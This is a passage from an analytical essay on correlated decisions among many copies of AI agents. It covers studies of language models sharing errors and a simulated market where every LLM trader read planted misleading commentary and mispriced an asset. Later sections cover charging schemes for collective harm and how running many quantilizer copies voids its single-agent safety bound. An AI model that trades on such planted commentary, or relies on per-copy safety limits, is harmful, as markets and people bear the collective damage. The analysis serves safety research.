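Suppose N agents each choose a number, such as how many shares to sell. Each choice has variance v, which measures how much it changes from one occasion to the next. Any two agents' choices have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

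The variance of the total is the sum of N variances of v each, plus N(N − 1) terms of rv each, one for every ordered pair of agents. The average is the total divided by N, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by N²:

variance of the average = (1 − r)v/N + rv.

As the number of agents grows, the term (1 − r)v/N, which comes from their separate variation, shrinks, while the common component, rv, stays the same.

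The average of M independent choices has variance v/M. Setting this equal to the formula above gives the *effective number* of independent deciders in a group of N:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges, which can never exceed 1/r when r is above zero. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. That panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise this to at most about 2.6.

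| Correlation | Effective number of 10 agents | Of 100 agents | Of 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between agents' choices removes most of the independence from a group of 1,000, though it would be hard to notice in a test of a few agents.

The formula does not measure harm from a shared habit that never varies. In Ezaki and colleagues' study, the commuters who had been warned took the same road nearly every day, so their choices had little variance, but they were stuck in a jam.

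The correlation also doesn't determine how often a group crosses a threshold. Suppose two populations of 1,000 agents have about the same correlation. In both, each agent acts 1% of the time, and 50 or more acting at once causes a disaster. In the first population, the agents all copy a single decision on 10% of days and decide separately on the rest, so they cause a disaster about once in 1,000 days. In the second, something alarms the agents on about 9% of days, when each has an 11% chance of acting, and nobody acts on other days. About 110 agents act on an alarming day, which causes a disaster nearly every time.

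The correlation is 0.1 in both populations. The second also causes disasters more often than a thousand perfect copies, which would cause one on 1% of days. When the threshold is low, a weak reaction that many agents share can be more dangerous than perfect copying.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Guneet Kohli tested nine AI judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer most of 100 people had given counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

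The panel scored 72.0%, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Guneet Kohli estimates that human panels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so people's errors are also correlated, but less than the models'. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their correlation to 0.456.

Copies of the same model make much more similar errors than different models do. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent deciders. For different models, the correlation was 0.591, and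 30 agents were equivalent to 1.65 independent deciders.

Averaging the answers of 30 copies of the model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. The error would have fallen by 74–79% if the copies' answers had been centred on the right one. On any one question, the copies varied independently around the same wrong answer, so averaging mostly brought the result closer to that wrong answer.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* explains that temperature has little effect because it can only add randomness to the distribution of answers that a model already has. Three rounds of debate made the agents in Fortuna and Bertalanič's teams agree more, reducing the spread within teams by 93%, but left their shared error unchanged.

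Different models often choose the same wrong answer as well. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. On one benchmark, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two have no publicly known connection.

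Using different models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by 12 models and found that programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same one, but no combination beat the best single model. Retraining the same model from a different random start helps less. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), adding a judge retrained this way was worth only 0.11 of an independent judge.

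Lowering the correlation between models' errors may also prevent few shared errors if the models are often wrong. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. The share of false claims that both accept is 0.04 + 0.16r, where r is the correlation between their errors. That share is 9.8% if r is 0.36 and 8.2% if r is 0.26. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured almost the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same family. With one way of reading the models' internal states, shared acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose slightly.

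The correlation between two models depends on the task. Claude and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60, the highest of any pair on Guneet Kohli's panel. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 different tasks, their correlation was 0.12, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), correlations between models ranged from −0.45 on a task about molecules to 0.50 on a route-planning problem. A low correlation on a quiz is therefore weak evidence that two models would sell at different times.

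### When agreement among traders helps

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So, De Simone, Pozniak and Lo directly measured the correlation between models' trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They asked each model five times per scenario and averaged its answers.

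Some agreement between traders is desirable. If an asset is worth $120 and costs $100, every trader should want to buy. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between value and price, and removed that part of its decisions. They then compared what was left, such as reactions to trends or to analysts' opinions, across all 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar leftover behaviour, whether capability was measured by a knowledge benchmark or by public chatbot ratings. Having the same developer made no significant difference. The variance of one model's leftover behaviour was 0.021, and averaging over any number of such models could not reduce it below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging over many of them reduces the variance by at most as much as averaging over 2.1 independent models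 would.

The link with capability is based on only seven models. Each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Averaging five answers per scenario removes some of each model's random variation, so the models look more alike than they would in single trades. Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models may learn the same patterns from overlapping data, or that training on human preferences may push them towards the same responses, but they tested neither explanation.

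They then simulated a market for one asset whose true value started at 100, rose to 120 and fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model that saw a noisy estimate of the true value. As LLM agents replaced random traders, the average gap between the price and the true value shrank for all three models they tested. With only LLM traders, the average gap was between about 1.3 and 2.1, and it was smallest for the model that traded most aggressively on mispricing.

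Similarity helped here because the agents shared the right response. When they all saw that the asset was too cheap, they bought it, and their combined buying corrected the price.

The benefit disappeared when every agent read the same misleading commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only LLM traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times that in a market of random traders. The share of LLM trades that pushed the price towards the asset's true value fell from 100% with harmless commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

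This experiment is better evidence about shared information than about shared models. The commentary told agents to trade on a lower estimate, so it would probably have misled a single agent too. Each market contained only one model, so the experiment did not test whether mixing models would help. But all three models failed, which gives little reason to expect that it would.

### Different models or different rules

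Nagaraj and Lee argue that the risk from a shared model has to be reduced before anything goes wrong. In their example, a fault in the shared model has a 3% chance of harming every agent by 1 unit. Each agent also does an average of 0.15 units of unrelated harm, so the expected harm per agent is 0.18 units.

For a large population, the average over the worst 5% of cases is much higher, at 0.75. The fault occurs in three-fifths of those cases, which adds 0.6 to the usual 0.15. Adding agents doesn't lower this average, and if the harm is irreversible, neither does checking after the agents have acted. Removing the agents' ability to take the dangerous action does lower it, as does reducing the share of agents exposed to the fault. The paper's main policy advice is therefore to limit dependence on any single model.

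That advice doesn't address the common component that appears when agents defer to one another more under stress, even if they all run on different models. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the expected harm is 0.17, but the average harm over the worst 5% of cases is 0.29. Dividing the agents into 16 groups that face separate conditions removes about four-fifths of the difference, but this would be hard to do in a market-wide panic. No experiment has yet tested whether AI agents defer to one another more under stress.

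*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Saurabh Kohli, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about what to diversify. Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated AI agents that manage investments in 20 shares for many clients. One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Combined with Ross and colleagues' estimate of how much models agree, that share implies that the agents hold the equivalent of about 2.0 independent opinions. Spreading clients perfectly across many providers would raise the number only to 3.5.

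The whole market fell because agents cut their total holdings together, not because they had similar opinions. An agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it, so similar opinions mostly moved money between shares. Half of the agents followed an automatic rule to hold less when prices became volatile, and 30% had a rule to halve their holdings after a 15% loss. The agents also traded at once, and more clients consulted them after a large price move.

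The table shows how several changes affected the size of the worst 1% of five-day falls that the agents caused when they managed 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | no measurable change |
| Large random noise in each agent's opinions | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Cap on agents' daily trading when it surges | 35% smaller |
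| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | 52% smaller |
| Slower trades, cap and different settings together | 63% smaller |

The random noise backfired because agents kept changing their decisions and traded about ten times as much, which cost their clients a lot. Combining slower trades, a cap and varied settings had no measurable cost to clients. This combination reduced the worst falls by 59–70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

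Diversifying providers reduced the harm when false bad news reached only one provider's agents. The market fell by about 1.05% when that provider was dominant, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the news reached every provider's agents, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3% regardless of the number of providers.

These results largely reconcile the two arguments. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the fault comes through the shared model, so agents that don't use it are safe by definition. Saurabh Kohli's risk rules are separate from the language model and respond to market prices, so changing the model cannot change when they trigger a sale. The finding that provider diversity doesn't prevent market-wide selling depends on that separation and on the assumption that opinions mostly move money between shares. The effective number near 2.0 depends on neither, but it relies on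 Ross and colleagues' small set of models and on the assumption that 40% of each agent's variation is specific to the client.

Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, and Saurabh Kohli's agents follow fixed rules. Neither model contains a working language model. Wang and Saxena's agents used a language model to decide when to sell. For agents like those, varying the settings of separate risk software would not change the main source of selling, although slower trades and a cap could still limit the damage.

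## Can a cost attached to each action capture the harm?

Caps on trading and varied risk settings restrict what agents can do. Economists more often suggest putting a price on each action and letting agents decide whether to take it. Engineers use a similar approach when they train AI agents with penalties.

A cost attached to each action *measures* harm if the costs of all the actions add up to the total harm, H(n), and *steers* agents if those who bear it end up choosing what is best for the group. It can do one well and the other badly. In Pigou's example, each driver bears their own travel time, and these times add up exactly to the total. The cost therefore measures the harm perfectly, but it still leads all the drivers onto the same road, which is not best for the group.

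The example of 1,000 agents, who cause a harm of 1,000,000 once 50 of them act, is a good test of both jobs. To test steering, suppose each agent who acts gains 10. The best outcome is then for 49 agents to act, which gains 490 in total and causes no harm. If all 1,000 act, they gain 10,000 but cause 1,000,000 of harm.

### A fixed cost

Suppose that a fixed cost c gives the right total for any number of agents, so that nc = H(n) for every n. The marginal harm of the nth agent is then

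H(n) − H(n−1) = nc − (n−1)c = c.

A fixed cost per action gives the right total harm for every number of agents, n, if and only if each agent adds the same amount of harm. Plotted against n, total harm is then a straight line that starts at zero, and the slope of that line is the cost to attach to each action. A fixed cost therefore works for litter, but it must give the wrong total at some n for speakerphones or wild garlic, where harm is not linear.

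A regulator could still pick a fixed cost that never understates the harm. In the threshold example, 50 actions must cost at least 1,000,000, so each must cost at least 20,000. Ten harmless actions would then cost 200,000, and 1,000 actions would cost 20,000,000, which is 20 times the real harm. No agent would pay 20,000 to gain 10, so nobody would act and the group would miss the 490 it could have gained safely.

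A lower cost can be right on average if the agents' joint behaviour is known. Suppose again that each of the 1,000 agents acts 1% of the time. If they decide separately, the expected harm is almost zero, and so is the right cost per action. If they are copies that all make the same decision, the expected harm is 10,000. They take ten actions on average, so the right cost is 1,000 per action. An agent can apply a fixed cost without knowing about the others, but whoever sets it has to know the harm curve and how strongly the agents' choices are correlated.

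### The harm that one more agent adds

Pigou wanted people to pay for the marginal harm they cause. *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (2021) credits him with first proposing this kind of pricing for public goods. The economist William Vickrey later argued for road tolls that rise and fall with traffic.

In Pigou's example, the second road takes x hours when a fraction x of drivers use it, and each driver on it adds a total of x hours to the other drivers' trips. A toll worth x hours of a driver's time makes that road equivalent to a 2x-hour drive. The first road takes 1 hour, so drivers have no reason to prefer either road when x is ½. Half of them take each road, and the average drive falls from 60 minutes to 45.

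The drivers benefit only if they get the toll money back. At the best split, those on the second road drive for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half an hour, so they are no better off than before. But the revenue is worth 15 minutes per driver, so sharing it equally among all drivers leaves each with the equivalent of a 45-minute drive.

This toll guides drivers' choices well, but adding up their marginal costs overstates the total travel time. Drivers on the second road spend x² hours there, while their marginal costs add up to 2x², because the sum counts each delay once for the driver who suffers it and again for the driver who causes it.

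A fixed toll of half an hour would produce the same split until conditions changed. If roadworks lengthen the trip on the first road to an hour and a half, the best split puts three-quarters of the drivers on the second road. The toll of x hours produces that split without any adjustment. With the fixed toll, the travel time plus the toll on the second road never exceeds an hour and a half, so everyone takes that road.

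A planner can keep such a toll up to date without working out the best split in advance. William Sandholm proposed charging drivers at each moment for the delay they cause in current traffic, while they gradually learn which route suits them. Fujishima (2025) explains in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* that this leads traffic to the best split from any starting point if all drivers value their time equally. If they don't, the planner has to know who is on each road as well as how many. Delaying 60 drivers by a minute costs them £10 in total if they value an hour at £10, and £40 if they value it at £40. Fujishima shows that even with this information, charging drivers the exact cost of the delay they currently cause may not lead traffic to the best split from every starting point.

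### Where marginal harm fails

Marginal harm is useless as a measure when the harm depends on a threshold. If exactly 50 agents act, any one of them could have prevented the disaster by staying out, so each is assigned the full harm of 1,000,000, and the total assigned is 50 times the actual harm. If 100 act, no single agent could have prevented it, so each is assigned zero.

A charge equal to each action's marginal harm is always zero for agents that are copies of each other. If it takes 50 agents to cause a disaster, one agent's action changes the outcome only when exactly 49 others act. When 1,000 copies make the same decision, the number of others acting is either 0 or 999, so each copy's marginal harm is zero even though together they cause the disaster every time they act.

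With this charge, the agents can end up at the best outcome or at one of the worst. If 49 are acting, they pay nothing, and nobody else joins because anyone who did would have to pay 1,000,000. If all 1,000 are acting, they also pay nothing, and each would lose 10 by stopping. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, so agents who start out acting together have no reason to leave the bad one.

Something similar can happen on roads. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) calculated how bad an equilibrium can be under different tolls when the number of drivers is finite. The table gives the highest ratio, across all road networks, of total travel time in equilibrium to the lowest possible total. The columns show how steeply travel times can rise with the number of cars.

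| Toll on each road | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 9.58 | 41.54 |
| Marginal harm | 3.00 | 13.00 | 57.36 |
| Best fixed toll | 2.15 | 5.33 | 18.36 |
| Best toll that varies with traffic | 2.01 | 5.10 | 15.55 |

The limit of 4/3 for linear roads applies to traffic modeled as a continuous flow, where one car has no effect on congestion. Marginal-cost tolls always produce the best outcome in that model. With separate cars, the tolls still make the best outcome an equilibrium, but they allow other equilibria that can be worse than any equilibrium without tolls. These are worst cases, though, and on a given network marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of drivers grows, according to earlier work that Paccagnan and colleagues cite.

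The fixed tolls in the table do surprisingly well, even though they cannot measure the harm. A planner can set each of these tolls, and each of the best varying tolls, from how travel time rises on that road alone, without knowing the rest of the network or where drivers are going. Paccagnan and colleagues compare the best varying tolls with existing tolls that use all of this information, and find that the ratio for linear roads improves only from 2.012 to 2 with the extra information.

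Developers use marginal contributions to train teams of AI agents too. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a method that calculates each agent's credit from how the team's result would change if that agent were missing and the others acted as before. This makes sense for a team whose members have distinct roles. But if 100 interchangeable agents caused the disaster in the threshold example, the same calculation would assign no blame to any of them.

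### Charging agents in order

If agents act one after another, each can pay for the harm added at that point. The payments always add up to the total, because every term except the last and the first cancels:

[H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(n) − H(n−1)] = H(n) − H(0) = H(n).

In the office, the first speakerphone caller pays nothing, the second pays 2, and the tenth pays 18, for a total of 90. If each of the ten paid 18, the marginal harm of the last caller, the total would be 180.

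This charge also works well when the harm has a threshold. The first 49 agents are charged nothing and act. The next agent faces a charge of 1,000,000 and stays out, as does every agent after it. For this to work, someone has to know the harm curve and keep a running count, and each agent has to see its charge before deciding.

When copies decide at the same time, their decisions have no order. An exchange could still rank their trades by arrival time, but only after the agents have decided. A lottery could also assign the agents an order afterwards. One of the 1,000 would then owe 1,000,000 and the rest nothing, so an agent deciding whether to act would face an average charge of 1,000.

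Charging in order can also miss the harm an action causes by triggering other actions. In the bank with 100 depositors, the forty-first withdrawal destroyed 0.5 units directly and led to others that destroyed 19.5. Each later depositor would pay for the 0.5 units their own withdrawal destroyed, so the total would be right, but the depositor who triggered the run would pay no more than anyone else.

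### Sharing the harm out

The simplest way to get the right total without ordering the agents is to divide the harm equally, charging each agent that acts H(n)/n. In the threshold example, the charge is 20,000 each if 50 act and 1,000 each if all 1,000 do. These charges also steer the agents to the best outcome, because when 50 or more act, each is charged at least 1,000 for a gain of 10 and wants to stop.

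Assigning each driver an equal share of the harm does not change which road drivers choose in Pigou's example, because that share is their own travel time, which they already bear. Assigning each driver their marginal harm works well here but can fail at a threshold, where equal shares can work.

When agents differ, the usual way to divide a total among them is the *Shapley value*. Each agent's share is the amount it would add to the total, averaged over every order in which the agents could have acted. Suppose a bridge holds 10 tonnes and its collapse costs 60. An 8-tonne lorry and two 3-tonne vans drive onto it. The lorry triggers the collapse in four of the six possible orders and each van does in one, so the lorry's share is 40 and each van's is 10. Marginal harm would assign 60 to the lorry and nothing to the vans, because the lorry and one van are enough to collapse the bridge.

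The Shapley value gives identical agents equal shares of the harm. When agents differ, computing it requires knowing how much harm every possible group of them would do. Three vehicles form only eight groups, counting the empty one, but 300 different robots form about 10⁹⁰.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, examined whether these methods also reward better behaviour. When a team falls short of the best result its agents could have achieved together, the Shapley value always divides the exact shortfall among them, but an agent that changes its behaviour in a way that helps the team can end up with more blame. Blaming each agent for the improvement it could have made alone never has that effect. However, the total blame can then exceed the shortfall, or be very small when the agents could only have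 done better by changing together. The researchers propose a method that avoids excessive blame and never blames an agent more for helping the team, but it leaves part of the shortfall unassigned.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) applies shared penalties to harm that robots cause only in combination. In one example, warehouse robots carrying large shelves block a narrow corridor that people use. A central monitor calculates the penalty for the whole group, then calculates how much each robot could have reduced it by changing something under its control, such as the size of its shelf, while the others stayed the same. Robots that could have reduced the penalty more get a larger share, and the monitor scales the shares to add up to the joint penalty.

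Their formula assigns every robot some blame even if none could have helped alone. If all 100 robots in a warehouse blocked the corridor and no single one could have cleared it, each would get a hundredth of the penalty, even though its marginal harm would be zero.

The monitor needs a measure of the joint harm in advance or has to learn one from human feedback. The penalties are also based on the robots' original plans, so they don't account for problems that might arise when all the robots change plans at once. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a separate model to predict penalties in situations that have not yet occurred.

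### The cost if everyone did it

An agent that cannot see what others are doing can ask what would happen if everyone did the same. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2022) calls this *universalization* and notes that it takes a lot of effort and information. The corresponding cost of each action is H(N)/N, the harm if all N agents acted, divided equally among them. In the threshold example, this is 1,000.

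The cost is fixed regardless of what others actually do, so it can't be right for every n. The table compares the agents' combined cost under each kind of cost.

| Cost attached to each action | 10 act | 50 act | 100 act | 1,000 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real harm | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fixed, never too low | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Marginal harm | 0 | 50,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
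| In order of action | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Equal shares | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| If everyone did it | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The universalized cost gives the correct total harm only when no agents act or all of them do. Perfect copies all make the same choice, so the total is always correct for them. The cost also leads them to choose well, since no copy would accept a cost of 1,000 to gain 10. The proof that a fixed cost fails for non-linear harm relies on cases where only some agents act, which never occur with perfect copies.

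To calculate this cost, someone needs to know the harm at N, but doesn't need to know the rest of the curve or what anyone else is doing. N can be hard to determine, though. A copy of a language model has no direct way to tell how many other copies face the same choice.

### Partly universalized choices

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a partial version of this test. In *Homo moralis* (2013), they describe people who combine their own interest with what would be right if others acted in the same way. For two people, the value of choosing x when the other chooses y is

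(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x),

where π is the payoff and κ, between 0 and 1, is the person's degree of morality. At 0 the person is selfish, and at 1 they choose whatever would be best if both did it. Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Evolution and Kantian morality*, extend this to larger groups. In the simplest case, a person imagines that each of the others would switch to the same choice with probability κ. This is a way of judging choices, not a belief that others will really follow.

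*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) reports that laboratory studies have found an average κ of 0.13 and a maximum of 0.8. In the threshold example, suppose the harm falls equally on all 1,000 agents, so each loses 1,000 if the disaster happens. If nobody is acting yet, an agent with a κ of 0.13 imagines about 130 others joining in, foresees the disaster and doesn't act. An agent with a κ of 0.02 imagines only about 20 others joining in, foresees no disaster and acts.

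But if everyone else is already acting, even the first agent carries on. She imagines about 130 of the others stopping with her, which leaves about 870, so she expects the disaster either way. She would need a κ of about 0.95 to stop. Partial morality may therefore fail to end a bad equilibrium that it could have prevented.

### Universalizing a rule instead of an action

The test doesn't help when the best outcome requires people to do different things. In Ezaki and colleagues' example of two identical roads, trips take 100 minutes if everyone takes the same road, but only 60 if traffic splits evenly. The test makes both roads look equally bad, since everyone taking either one leads to a 100-minute trip.

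The solution is to universalize a *mixed strategy*, a rule that gives each action a probability. If all 50 commuters toss a coin, the average trip takes 60.8 minutes. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) discusses a starker case that Douglas Hofstadter devised. Twenty people can each send their name to a referee, and someone wins a prize only if exactly one name arrives. Nobody wins if everyone sends a name or if no one does. The best common rule is for each person to send their name with a probability of 1 in 20, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins.

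In the threshold example, the best common rule is for each agent to act with a probability of about 2.6%, so about 26 agents act on average. A planner could safely allow 49, but agents who choose at random need a safety margin because the number who act varies by chance.

These rules work only if the agents' random choices are independent. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, point out that imagining someone else following the same random rule could mean that they make a separate draw or that they do whatever the first person's draw produced. On the two roads, separate coin tosses work well, but a single toss that everyone follows puts all 50 cars on one road every day. In the threshold example, the best rule for agents who share one draw is never to act. A developer who universalizes a rule for copies of a model therefore has to know whether the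 copies randomize independently.

Finding the best rule can also be hard. Istrate proves that the general problem is NP-hard even with two players, so no known method solves every large case quickly. When several rules are equally good, agents also need a way to agree on one. If ten agents each choose at random between two equally good actions that earn a reward only when everyone picks the same one, their average payoff can be 1/512 of what it would be if they had agreed on one.

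The economist John Roemer proposed a different test for actions that come in amounts. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) explains that a person in Roemer's *Kantian equilibrium* considers each change as if everyone would change by the same proportion. Someone thinking of driving 10% more asks what would happen if everyone drove 10% more.

### Moral buyers and permits

An agent that already universalizes may count the same harm twice if it also pays a tax. Fosgerau and Weibull study a large market in which each purchase does environmental damage. A buyer with a κ of 0.13 treats 13% of the damage as her own cost. If such buyers all know that a purchase does 10 units of damage, the best tax is 8.7 instead of 10.

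That changes if buyers know that the government returns the revenue to everyone. A moral buyer then imagines others causing damage but also paying tax that comes back to the group. With a tax of 10, the returned revenue cancels out the damage, so she responds only to the price, and a tax equal to the damage is best after all.

Fosgerau and Weibull extend this result to damage that grows faster than the number of purchases. The planner has to set the tax at the marginal damage in the best outcome, which requires knowing that outcome. Their proof assumes that damage rises smoothly and ever more steeply, so it does not cover damage that jumps at a threshold.

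Permits would deal with the threshold more directly. If a regulator issued 49 and let the agents trade them, 49 agents would act without causing a disaster. A permit would sell for about 10, which is what acting is worth, so the price would lead to the right number of actions without reflecting the million units of harm. The regulator would need to know the threshold, but not how bad the disaster would be.

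### A fee that stops a bank run

A fixed cost can stop a bank run even though the outcome depends on how many people withdraw. Suppose the invented bank, whose loans pay 1.2 per unit at the end or 0.8 if sold early, keeps a fee of 0.2 from each withdrawal. A depositor who leaves early now gets 0.8 instead of 1, so the bank has to sell one unit of loans to pay each of them. After w withdrawals, it has 100 − w units left for 100 − w depositors, so each remaining depositor will get 1.2 however many others leave. Staying always pays more than leaving, so depositors no longer have a reason to run.

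The fee matches the externality. Without it, the first withdrawal costs the other depositors 0.3. The fee lets the bank keep 0.2 in cash, so it avoids selling 0.25 units of loans that will pay exactly 0.3 at the end.

Depositors who really need their money early pay for this protection. If 20 depositors have urgent bills, each of them gets 0.8 instead of 1, while each of the other 80 gets 1.2 instead of 1.125. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, depositors wanted a bank because it would insure them against this kind of urgent need for cash.

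The fee also stops working if the price of loans falls as the bank sells more of them. Suppose the first 20 units of loans sell for 0.8 each and the rest for 0.5. After 20 withdrawals, the bank has to sell 1.6 units to pay each further person 0.8. Once 49 people have left, those who stay can expect only 0.79, so they do better by leaving too. The bank runs out of loans after 70 withdrawals.

A state-dependent fee would solve this. If the bank pays each person who leaves whatever 1 unit of loans sells for at that moment, the first 20 get 0.8, later ones get 0.5, and everyone who stays still gets 1.2. To set this fee, the bank has to know the sale price at each withdrawal, which may be hard to judge in a panic.

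### Agents that ignore the price

All of these charges work only on agents that respond to costs. In Ezaki and colleagues' study, warned commuters stayed on a jammed road even though any one of them would have saved about 69 minutes by switching.

A toll equal to the delay each car causes others would have roughly doubled that incentive. With 47 cars on the crowded road, each adds 1.6 minutes to the trips of 46 others, or about 74 minutes in total. A car that moved to the other road would delay three others by about 5 minutes in total. With the toll, switching would have saved the equivalent of 138 minutes. But the agents already ignored a large saving, so there is little reason to expect a larger one to help. A visible charge might still have drawn their attention to the crowded road, but it would then have worked by informing them rather than by making the road more expensive.

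Carissimo and colleagues note that marginal-cost pricing depends on charges affecting drivers' choices, and that real road pricing reduces congestion mainly by discouraging trips, not by moving drivers to better routes. They tried steering simulated drivers with recommendations instead. The drivers were simple learning programs on a network with Braess's paradox, and an algorithm chose which recommendation each one saw as it learned. The right recommendations led them to the best overall pattern of routes without tolls, even when there were many drivers. But to choose those recommendations, the algorithm had to model how each driver would respond.

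## What copying does to a quantilizer's safety guarantee

A quantilizer's safety comes from a limit on how often it takes any one action, so it doesn't have to respond to tolls or fees. If a developer runs 1,000 copies, the limit still holds for each one, but together they can do far more than 1,000 times the harm that one copy would do alone.

### Where the limit comes from

A 0.1-quantilizer discards the 90% of the base distribution that its utility function ranks lowest. The probabilities of the remaining actions add up to 0.1, so the quantilizer multiplies each by ten to make them add up to 1. In general, if a person takes action a with probability p(a), a q-quantilizer takes it with probability Q(a), which is at most p(a)/q.

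Suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative. Multiplying both probabilities by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is a person's. Suppose a person is equally likely to take any of 100 actions, one of which does 50 units of harm. The person's expected harm is 0.5. A 0.1-quantilizer takes each of the ten actions it ranks highest 10% of the time, so its expected harm is 5 if the harmful action is among them and 0 if it isn't.

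No other design gets more utility while keeping this limit for every possible cost function. If an agent took some action more than 1/q times as often as a person would, a cost that fell only on that action would break the limit. An agent therefore does best by taking only the highest-scoring actions, each 1/q times as often as a person would, which is what a quantilizer does.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that the limit can fail if actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. Suppose half the traders in a falling market sell and half buy, and each sale costs others 1 unit while each purchase benefits others by 1 unit. The average hidden cost is zero, so the limit for a 0.5-quantilizer, which is twice the average, is also zero. But a 0.5-quantilizer that ranks selling above buying always sells, so its hidden cost is 1.

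Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score left out part of what the designer wanted. The quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the flawed score in all three tasks, but only the one that controlled a hopping robot did much better than an agent that imitated the demonstrations. Each agent worked alone, so the experiments cannot show what a population of quantilizers would do.

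### One theorem and two cost functions

The proof uses the same cost function, c(a), for the person and the quantilizer. That is reasonable for litter, but if an action's cost depends on what others do, replacing them with quantilizers changes c(a).

In the threshold example, 1,000 agents cause a harm of 1,000,000 if at least 50 of them act. Suppose that those who act share the harm equally, and that each person acts 1% of the time, independently of the others. If the utility function ranks acting above everything else, a 0.1-quantilizer acts 10% of the time. The table shows one agent's expected share of the harm.

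| Agent | Among 999 people | Among 999 quantilizers |
|---|---|---|
| Person | almost 0 | 100 |
| Quantilizer | almost 0 | 1,000 |

When the agents are quantilizers, about 100 of them act, so each one that acts has a share of the harm of about 10,000. A person would cause that much harm 1% of the time and a quantilizer 10% of the time, so the quantilizer's expected harm is exactly ten times the person's, as the theorem allows.

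The theorem only compares a quantilizer with a person when both act among the same kind of agents. Human records show how much harm a person does among other people, which is almost none. After the developer replaces everyone with quantilizers, the relevant harm is what a quantilizer does among other quantilizers, and the theorem doesn't limit how much greater that can be.

### From ten actions to a hundred

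If each of 1,000 agents acts independently with probability p, the chance that at least 50 act is

Σ C(1000, n) × pⁿ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁿ, for n from 50 to 1,000,

where C(1000, n) is the number of ways to choose n agents from 1,000. Quantilizing raises p from 0.01 to 0.01/q.

| q | Chance that each agent acts | Average number acting | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as people) | 1% | 10 | below 1 in 10¹⁸ |
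| 0.5 | 2% | 20 | below 1 in 100 million |
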